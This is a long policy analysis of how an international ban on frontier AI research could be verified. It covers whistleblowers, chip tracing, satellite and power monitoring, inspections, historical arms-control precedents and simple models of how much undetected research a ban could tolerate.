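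Signed attestations are even cheaper. Scher proposes that each high-risk organisation regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, saying that nobody there is doing or planning restricted research. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts and punishes false statements. Scher says attestations would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

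A company could choose five signatories who knew nothing. Inspectors could choose them at random instead, but five would still be too few. If 20 employees out of 1,000 were doing secret work, five random signatories would include at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time, and 50 would do so about 65 per cent of the time. Any secret worker who was chosen would have to lie in writing, refuse to sign or disclose the work. Most might lie, but refusing would be easier than making an accusation, and an unexplained refusal would give inspectors someone to interview.

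Scher also suggests research on lie detection, for use on researchers and on officials who would know about a covert project. The evidence for polygraphs, which record signs such as pulse, breathing and sweating, is weak. In a 2003 review, the US National Research Council considered an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests at the CIA while he was spying for Moscow. Scher argues that even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation, but if 200 innocent people failed for every spy who did, as in that example, most of those investigated would be honest researchers. Officials might also trust someone more because they had passed.

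### False and malicious reports

Large rewards attract bad information too. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Laboratories might report competitors to burden them with an inspection, and employees might accuse a manager they dislike.

The hope of asylum can also lead people to lie. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence around 2000 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his claims in its case for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted inventing them. American officials had relied on him without properly questioning him themselves, a mistake that inspectors could avoid.

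A hostile government could send false reports. A violator might invent enough suspicious sites to use up the 20 short-notice inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows in each country. Inspectors would need to ask everyone who sends a report for details they could check quietly, such as an address, a chip supplier or the names of colleagues. Suppose they received 200 reports about one country in a year and two were true. If both true reports and 5 per cent of the false ones passed this check, inspectors would have about 12 to pursue, which is within the limit.

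Penalties for false reports need to be designed carefully, because our engineer may not know whether her team's work is forbidden. If the penalties applied only to people who knowingly lie, she could report a suspicion without being punished for being wrong.

A real insider could offer unusually strong proof by handing over the secret method. Inspectors could compare small models trained with it to small models trained with approved methods, and for many techniques they would know within days whether it worked. But everyone who ran the test would learn a forbidden method, and because the international body would employ both Americans and Chinese, the method could spread to both countries. An agreement could ask reporters to prove their claims first with locations, names and purchase records, and to describe the method only to a few people approved by both governments.

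## Could intelligence agencies find a secret project?

If nobody on a secret team talks, rival governments have to find the project from outside. Intelligence agencies have looked for secret weapons programmes for decades, and have both missed real ones and reported ones that didn't exist. They could look for an AI project through its chips, electricity, payments, messages and staff. Training a frontier model on thousands of chips leaves far more of these traces than testing methods on a few dozen.

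### Following the chips

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so most sales leave a record. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips, or more than 60,000 clusters of 16, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. An agency that knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings holding only about 15 per cent of them.

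Agencies have caught large illegal purchases of AI chips. A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 after he and his company exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months, The Cipher Brief reports. American officials have also hidden location trackers in chip shipments, but only those already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Someone buying 16 H100s would spend about $500,000, or 0.3 per cent of Hsu's total, and might never attract an investigation.

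Small purchases can still show up if the buyer doesn't hide them. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, read Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips in that time, enough for three clusters of 16, for about $1.7 million. But a secret project wouldn't publish a contract. It could borrow two servers from a university that already owned them, and an agency would then have to notice that they had moved.

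A project could also rent chips. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect rentals, because cloud providers have their customers' names and payment details. A new customer who wanted 5,000 chips would stand out, but one who wanted 16 would look like a small start-up. Under MIRI's draft, though, most rented chips would sit in monitored data centres, so the project would also have to disguise its work from inspectors.

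### Heat and electricity

Agencies can look for the building as well as the chips. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and analysts can see a large one's cooling equipment in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment changes with the size of the data centre. The costs below use the 2025 price of an H100, and the last row applies the same ratios to a cluster at the draft's limit.

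| H100-equivalents | Cost of chips | Power | Cooling equipment outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 100 MW or more | very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | $3 million | 100 kW | ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container |
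| 16 | $500,000 | 16 kW | nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reveal most sites with 10,000 or more chips, if nobody has tried to hide them. The figure comes from a test of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single study can't establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than researchers have published.

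Electricity records could also help, because a busy data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most offices use less after dark. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for analysts to check individually. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 for those above 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Suppose analysts screened a million such customers in one country and wrongly flagged one in 1,000. Inspectors would have 1,000 innocent buildings to visit, which would take 50 years at the 20 short-notice inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows. Police could check them much faster, unless their own government ran the project. A search for 16-chip clusters would produce an even longer list of suspects, because each cluster draws only about as much power as two home chargers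 for electric cars.

Agencies might miss even a large site if a state deliberately hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A state could keep such a site off the public grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

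A state could put its chips on the seabed, where Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think this unlikely. They found that powering and cooling 100,000 chips underwater would be feasible, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix such clusters by hand. Analysts could rarely detect a working site by its heat, except in shallow, calm water. They would have a better chance during construction, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more probably build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial site.

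AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before a deal to slow AI. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, it estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, even if both countries did their jobs well. The middle estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Agencies might still find the project later, and AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. But a government that could lose track of that many chips has little hope of accounting for every group of 16 chips.

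### Money, messages and staff

The cost of a project affects how many people handle its money. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $441 million under the limits in MIRI's draft. Banks, suppliers and landlords would each see part of that spending. A team that only tested methods on 16 chips would pay about $14,000 a year for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If it paid ten researchers $300,000 a year each, its largest expense would be $3 million in salaries, which a government could easily hide in the budget of a university or an army.

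*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that agencies could look for front companies and watch industrial sites that a state might convert into data centres. Baker and colleagues add that suppliers could help, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Such a project would also need electricians, guards and managers in several places, and their calls and emails could reveal a new organisation even if the agency couldn't read them. But a small team can buy ordinary servers, install them itself and discuss everything in one room. Intercepting its messages would be useful mainly if the agency already suspected one of its members.

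Agencies could also recruit people close to the project. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make spies more important. It predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but also flood agencies with noise and disinformation. An agency would have far fewer potential recruits in a ten-person team than in a secret data centre with 500 staff. For a small team, it might do better to recruit people around the team, such as the official who approved its budget or a researcher's former partner.

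### When physicists stopped publishing

Missing publications have also revealed secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger, and announced it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing else on nuclear fission, which had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics. The leading American physicists had agreed to withhold their papers. Flyorov guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

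Flyorov was right, though Stalin's government had better information. Soviet spies in London had reported on British research into a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941. In September 1942 the government ordered its physicists to resume uranium research, and historians can't be sure how much Flyorov's letter contributed. He could infer from the silence that a project existed, but not where it was or how far it had got.

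The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its nuclear checks, and Scher thinks a research ban could use the same method. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a similar "watchboard" that would use keywords and other indicators to follow Chinese work towards general AI through public sources.

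Flyorov's inference depended on researchers in an open field suddenly ceasing to publish. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, and a ban would stop law-abiding researchers from publishing restricted work. Thousands of people would stop publishing at once, and ten cheats among them would look the same as the rest. Monitoring the literature would still catch people who defied the ban openly, as Scher expects some might for ideological reasons. It might also pick out a researcher who had moved into a permitted field, such as medical imaging, and then published nothing for two years, though many honest people who change careers also publish nothing.

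### What defectors revealed about Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and soon expanded its weapons research behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western scientists disagreed for years about the cause.

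Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave further details. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

By Alibek's account, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people. If Pasechnik was the first to expose it after about 16 years, the disclosure rate was one in roughly 480,000 person-years, or 0.0002 per cent per person per year. The rate among people who understood the programme must have been higher, since many staff probably knew little about its purpose. Western agencies failed to work out the programme's scale despite its tens of thousands of employees and large buildings. Much of the equipment could have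 made either vaccines or weapons.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Agencies also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites and reported nothing wrong. When the bombing began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but UN inspectors found after the war that the programme had used more than 20. In June 1991 the inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks hauling away machines for enriching uranium. Few analysts had expected to find them, because they used a method that the United States had abandoned after the 1940s. A covert AI project might similarly escape notice if its approach did not need the usual chips or experts.

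The opposite mistake followed in September 2002, when the British government published a dossier saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Britain joined the American-led invasion in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reviewed the intelligence and reported in July 2004. It found that assessments tended to overreact to earlier errors, which risked letting worst-case estimates lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom. MI6's postwar checks cast doubt on a high proportion of its human sources. The committee also criticised the dossier for not making clear enough how limited some of the intelligence was.

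Officials could easily repeat this reasoning about AI. In May 2025, after DeepSeek had surprised Washington, The Washington Times (2025) quoted Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, as saying "I assume that their best is behind the curtain". He thought Americans should always assume this. That may be prudent for a competitor planning its own research, but it would be unworkable as a rule for judging compliance, because a country could never show that it was complying, even if inspections found nothing.

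False reports also make true ones less convincing. Suppose again that there is a one-in-five chance that a rival has a secret project, and that an agency would find it half the time but would also report a project one time in ten when none existed. A report would then raise the chance to only about 56 per cent, so nearly half of such reports would be wrong.

Agencies have also succeeded in finding secret projects. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Agencies had found the plant before it started operating. But Iran had dug tunnels there for about 3,000 centrifuges, and testing a new training method requires nothing comparable.

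### The right to watch and the right to enter

Arms control treaties protect some kinds of spying. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" each used to monitor the other, or to defeat them through deliberate concealment. Later treaties, up to New START in 2010, included similar promises. MIRI's draft draws on the 1972 wording.

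Such a promise is most useful when there is something to see from outside. A government that hid a missile site under a false roof would clearly be breaking it, but researchers work indoors anyway, and governments wouldn't stop encrypting their messages. The promise also doesn't cover human spies, and espionage is a crime nearly everywhere, as the CIA journal article notes.

Inspections can settle doubts that satellite images leave. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that these images may be ambiguous and that a document from a national agency might be fake, so some agreements authorise inspections almost anywhere in a country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. The executive council can stop an abusive request,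 but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No member has ever used this power. An accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some violations, though it is hard to know how many.

The convention's timetable would also work better for inspecting large factories than small research teams. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they land, and the host can take up to 108 hours after they land to let them inside. The host has to start recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. A team with 16 H100s in two servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms, would have about a day to drive them away unrecorded. An agreement on AI research would need much faster access, perhaps within an hour or two by inspectors already stationed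 in the country.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites a precedent with more frequent inspections. From 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces 18 times a year. This shows that rivals can accept frequent visits at short notice. But the inspections covered declared bases, and both countries stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Arriving unannounced at an ordinary office building would be much more intrusive.

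Scher proposes international warrants to search homes, offices and computers. A judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve each one, which would limit both foreign overreach and lax policing by the host. To find a project's written records, inspectors would need the power to copy drives and demand passwords. Nuclear inspectors can find uranium particles by wiping surfaces, but a deleted training method leaves no similar physical trace.

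MIRI's draft would combine these powers with ordinary police work. Scher and colleagues want intelligence and law-enforcement agencies in member countries to work together to find chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, power monitoring and tips. If a member state ran the secret project, the other members would have to rely on their own agencies and the 20 inspections.

### Keeping track of former AI researchers

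The search would be easier if agencies knew whom to watch. MIRI's draft would let officials track leading researchers, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that agencies would watch a rival's researchers for sudden changes in behaviour. One researcher taking a vaguely described job would mean little, but it would be much more suspicious if six former colleagues all left their jobs in the same month, stopped travelling abroad and moved to the same town. During the Second World War, dozens of well-known American physicists left their universities for a laboratory whose only public address was a post office box in Santa Fe.

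If officials track 5,000 people, and in an ordinary year 5 per cent of them move to employers that won't say what the work is, there are 250 cases to investigate. A secret project that hired ten of the 5,000 would raise that total by only 4 per cent. Agencies would have to look for groups rather than individuals, but a careful project would recruit people who had never worked together.

Tracking researchers would be least reliable when a ban began. Thousands would lose their jobs at about the same time, and many would move to other fields, other cities or government work. Recruiting for a secret project would be easiest in those months. Officials could prepare by recording who worked where before the ban took effect, but they would need cooperation from companies that keep their staff lists private. A project could also hire able graduates whom nobody was tracking, or use AI systems for most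 of the work.

Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed and left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. To keep them from selling their skills, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which started funding their civilian research in 1994. A fund like this for former AI researchers would give them another way to earn a living and give inspectors a friendlier reason to ask each year what they were doing.

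Most people under observation would be obeying the law. Scher and colleagues answer the fear of repression by arguing that uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That is a reason to accept some risk, but it leaves open what happens to a researcher's travel records. Limits on who can see the data, and how long they can keep it, would matter a lot to people who disagree with their government.

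### Evidence that a government can't show

Acting on a source's information is more dangerous for the source when the project is small. Suppose a member of a ten-person team tells a foreign agency where the team works. If the agency's government demands an inspection of that address, the host government will know that one of about ten people talked. In a project with 5,000 staff, many more people would be under suspicion. To protect a source in a small project, the agency may prefer to wait for more information while the research continues.

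Accusing a rival without showing the evidence is also difficult, particularly since the Iraq War. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite images to the UN Security Council. He also repeated false claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which came from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. Allies who remember that presentation will want to check evidence for themselves.

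A government can share its evidence with inspectors, but that doesn't guarantee them access. In February 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its governing board satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The images persuaded the board, but North Korea refused the agency's request to inspect the sites and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

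In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. The United States told the IAEA only in April 2008 that it had been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited that June, after Syria had cleared the site, and still found particles of uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very probably a reactor. If a government destroyed a suspected AI laboratory, inspectors who arrived nine months later might find nothing to show whether the suspicion was right.

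Inspectors could protect a source by mixing visits prompted by tips with random ones. If they picked 15 of their 20 sites a year at random, the host country couldn't easily tell which visits had followed a tip, but the inspectors could follow up only five tips a year there. An agency could also use the source's information to look for independent evidence, such as a purchase record or a company registration, and then show only that evidence.

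Scher and colleagues say that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement. A private forum would let them raise a suspicion before making that choice. SALT I created one, the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed possible violations privately. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The United States complained through the commission and in public, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A government accused of running a project with ten researchers and two servers could deny it for longer, because its accuser might have no photographic evidence.

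## How much undetected research could a ban tolerate?

A government that suspects its rival of hiding ten researchers may accept the risk. The ten might spend years finding nothing useful, and if they did find something, other countries might still have time to respond. A second government with the same intelligence reports might refuse to sign the agreement because it thinks a single successful project could be fatal. More evidence wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement, which is about how much hidden research is tolerable.

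### Finding cheating before it matters

Arms-control officials treat this as a question of whether verification is "adequate", since no government can expect to find all cheating. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered verification adequate if it is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one side hides five more, the military balance hardly changes, so a treaty can pass this test even if nobody would find the five.

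Officials can change what counts as adequate. The Reagan administration replaced the "adequate" standard of the 1970s with a stricter "effective" one that gave more weight to on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. A government can also sign an agreement that doesn't meet its own standard. According to a 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal, officials should admit when effective verification isn't possible, but may still pursue the agreement if it serves the country's interests. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections. The United States had already renounced those weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. Governments value AI much more, and would probably want better checks before giving any of it up.

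*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the test to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs. Daley argues that if inspectors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would have even less time, because a method is easier to copy than a model.

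Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, and they compare the danger of a single one to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. They contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb. Because MIRI's standard applies only to superintelligence, a ban could miss many small experiments and still meet it, as long as none of them brought anyone close to building one.

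### Three inspections or seven

Governments had a similar argument over nuclear tests. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. American officials wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet officials thought the inspectors would be spies.

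In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time magazine's chronology. In 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and resumed testing. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. The conversation had been informal and without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets would go no higher than three.

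Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. An invented example shows why an expert couldn't have chosen between them. Suppose 50 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union looked like possible tests, and the government hid one test among them. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If it hid ten tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 43 per cent with three inspections and 74 per cent with seven. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so their chances were probably better than this. Even so, seven inspections might have exposed a large testing programme but could easily have missed a single test. Whether that was good enough depended on how much one test would have helped Soviet weapons designers.

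In July 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators then left underground nuclear tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States had no plans to give up underground testing, and in August it began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

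Supporters of compute-only rules propose a similar bargain, banning what inspectors can check and leaving the rest alone. But legal research would steadily make a compute cap harder to enforce, whereas underground tests didn't make atmospheric tests any harder to detect.

Doubters in the test-ban debate also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Drawing on a history by Nancy Gallagher, Daley explains that muffling was possible but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions. Opponents of a ban chose assumptions that made muffling look easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be. Daley expects people to use hypothetical evasions in the same way against an AI agreement. A hidden cluster of 16 chips is an obvious candidate, so negotiators would need an estimate of how much damage it could do.

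### How fast a leaky ban would wear out

A simple model can give a rough answer. Suppose that before the ban, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, which is MIRI's estimate of past progress. If a share *e* of the old research effort continues in secret, the total gain in efficiency after *t* years is

gain = 3^(t × e^a)

The exponent *a* sets how progress depends on effort. If *a* is 1, progress is proportional to effort, so a tenth of the effort makes a tenth of the progress. If *a* is 0.5, progress is proportional to the square root of effort, so a tenth of the effort still makes about a third of the progress. The exponent could be this low if many teams had been duplicating one another's work before the ban.

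For *e*, the only available figure is Scher's speculative guess of 1 to 10 per cent.

| Effort that continues | Progress depends on | Gain after ten years | What a run of 10^24 FLOP could then match | Years until a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | effort | 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 21 |
| 10% | square root of effort | 32-fold | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| 1% | effort | 1.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 210 |
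| 1% | square root of effort | 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 21 |

If secret research made training three times as efficient, a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3. With a 32-fold improvement, it could come close to Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The approved-methods list should stop anyone from using the secret methods on monitored clusters, so the improvement would matter mainly on hidden chips, or if a government expelled the inspectors.

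More efficient methods would also shorten training on hidden chips. A model that would take 16 H100s two years to train could take eight months with methods three times as efficient, and 23 days with methods 32 times as efficient.

Leakage also reduces the time other governments have to respond. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train with the methods known when the ban began, and a state has 10,000 hidden H100s. Training would take about 117 days at first, 39 days after a threefold efficiency gain, and less than four days after a 32-fold gain. Under MIRI's draft, an accused government would have five days to explain itself, and a further day to open a suspected site once the agreement's council calls for an inspection. Those deadlines might be short enough to catch a 39-day run, but a four-day run would be over before inspectors arrived.

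Nobody has measured which exponent is right for AI research. AI companies keep many methods secret and probably rediscover one another's, which favours the square root. But people breaking a ban couldn't publish or share their results. If the remaining 10 per cent of effort were split equally among 50 isolated teams, each would have 0.2 per cent of the old total. Even with the square root, ten years of work would make one team's methods only about 1.6 times as efficient. A single state project could avoid this problem by putting its researchers together.

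The other inputs could be wrong too. If progress before the ban was tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess for all training, 10 per cent of the effort would produce a tenfold gain in ten years in the proportional case and about 1,450-fold in the square-root case. AI systems could also raise *e*. If they let the remaining researchers do ten times as much work, 10 per cent of the old workforce would match the old level of effort, unless a shortage of chips limited their work.

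In the model, gains arrive smoothly, but a big discovery comes all at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years' progress. Suppose the whole field would make one discovery of that size per decade on average. With 10 per cent of the field's effort, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 10 per cent if the rate of discovery is proportional to effort, and 27 per cent if it is proportional to the square root of effort.

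### Insurance against leaks

Governments could allow for some undetected research by lowering the compute cap on a schedule. Cutting it by about 10 per cent a year would offset a threefold gain over ten years. A 32-fold gain would need cuts of about 29 per cent a year, which would bring the cap down to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The other limits would have to fall as well. The threshold above which training needs permission would drop to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in under six hours, and the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink to half an H100. Many universities and small companies would then need permission for ordinary work. MIRI considers lowering the cluster limit to eight H100s if necessary, but warns that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may already be quite difficult.

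MIRI's draft has no fixed schedule for lowering the limits. The head of its technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The United States or China could therefore veto the reduction while secretly benefiting from forbidden research. With an automatic schedule, the limits would fall unless both countries agreed to stop the reductions, though law-abiding users would face tighter limits even if nobody was cheating.

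The draft would also let officials test models trained under the cap and lower the limits if capability was rising. The tests would reveal any progress that reached declared training runs. But a careful cheat would keep a secret method out of those runs, so even if the tests showed no improvement, that wouldn't prove research had stopped.

A second kind of insurance is to set the cap far below the danger level. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress, but acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. If the true level were 10^26 FLOP with the methods known at the start of the ban, the buffer would be 100-fold. With 10 per cent of the research effort continuing, it would last about 42 years in the proportional case and 13 years in the square-root case. One discovery as big as the Transformer would cut it to 14-fold. The drawback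 of a wide margin is that it forbids many models that would have been useful and harmless. The margin also shrinks while governments negotiate, because one year of unrestricted research uses up as much of it as ten years of research at 10 per cent of the effort in the proportional case.

Keeping existing methods secret would slow cheats down at the start. Scher suggests that if companies stopped publishing or leaking their methods, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the frontier. In the model, a six-month lag leaves a project's methods about 1.7 times less efficient. With 10 per cent of the pre-ban effort, catching up would take about five years if progress is proportional to effort, or a year and a half if it scales with the square root of effort. Scher notes that this initial delay would give no continuing assurance that secret projects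 weren't advancing. A state that had already stolen the methods would not be delayed, although it might guard them well enough to stop them spreading.

Governments could also try to contain AI systems that are good at AI research. The closest precedent Scher finds is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, extended its controls to software for breaking into computers. But companies couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, and tighter secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to study the risks.

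Deterrence reduces the number of people who try to cheat. In the model, cutting continuing research effort from 10 to 1 per cent reduces the gain from 32-fold to threefold. Scher expects people to obey partly because they fear detection and punishment and partly because the research would become shameful, and he thinks penalties could include prison. A company that cared only about money would compare its expected gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. To deter it, the fine would have to be more than 3.3 times the gain if that chance were 30 per cent, and more than 20 times if it were 5 per cent. Harsh penalties therefore can't fully make up for weak detection, and they may frighten researchers away from legal work near the boundary.

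Punishing a state is harder. MIRI's draft starts with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and allows sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* says that responding effectively to violations is probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. Rivals may doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear-armed country over a suspected laboratory. If the threat were credible, a mistaken accusation could start a war.

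### When separate checks fail together

Detection is also less reliable than the number of checks suggests. Suppose tips to the police, audits of chip sales, insider reports and foreign spying each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent.

If the government itself runs the project, it can order the police to ignore tips, alter the sales records and threaten the families of insiders. If it also controls the press, a worker has nowhere in the country to publish. Three of the four channels could then fail for the same reason, leaving only foreign spies, who have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project. If inspectors thought the government was equally likely to be shielding the project or unaware of it, their overall chance of finding it would be 53 per cent.

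Checks are more likely to be independent if people with opposing interests run them. MIRI's draft has the United States and China each run their own verification, and requires the technical body to give both countries everything it learns. Neither could then suppress the other's findings. The two countries could still share a blind spot or rely on the same false source.

The draft's short-notice inspections have a more serious weakness. Each one needs the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a three-quarters vote can stop an inspection. Adopting that rule would make the inspections a more independent check, but it would also expose both countries to more unwanted searches.

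Signs of guilt can share a cause too. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a secret AI project, and an agency notices unexplained chip purchases, a new guarded building and several researchers who have stopped travelling. If each sign is twice as likely with a project as without one, and the signs are otherwise independent, the chance rises to 67 per cent. But a secret, legal military computing centre could explain all three. If the signs always came together, seeing all three would be no stronger evidence than seeing one, and the chance would rise only to 33 per cent.

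Governments could keep adding checks, but each one may reveal information beyond whether a state is complying. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, and the doubts lead its rival to demand more access. He suggests that both sides test verification equipment together before negotiating positions harden, to learn what it detects and what secrets it reveals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. This advice mainly concerns AI development that needs thousands of chips, and the gap in monitoring small research teams may last much longer.

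### Whether a ban would favour cheats

Critics can use this weakness to argue that a ban rewards secretive countries, because a hidden laboratory would keep working after law-abiding ones closed and might eventually have the best methods in the world.

Supporters reply that refusing a ban would not protect an honest country from a hidden project, because governments in a race also hide their best work. A race would also have no declared chips, resident inspectors or promise not to interfere with satellites. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but may appear as governments recognise what is at stake.

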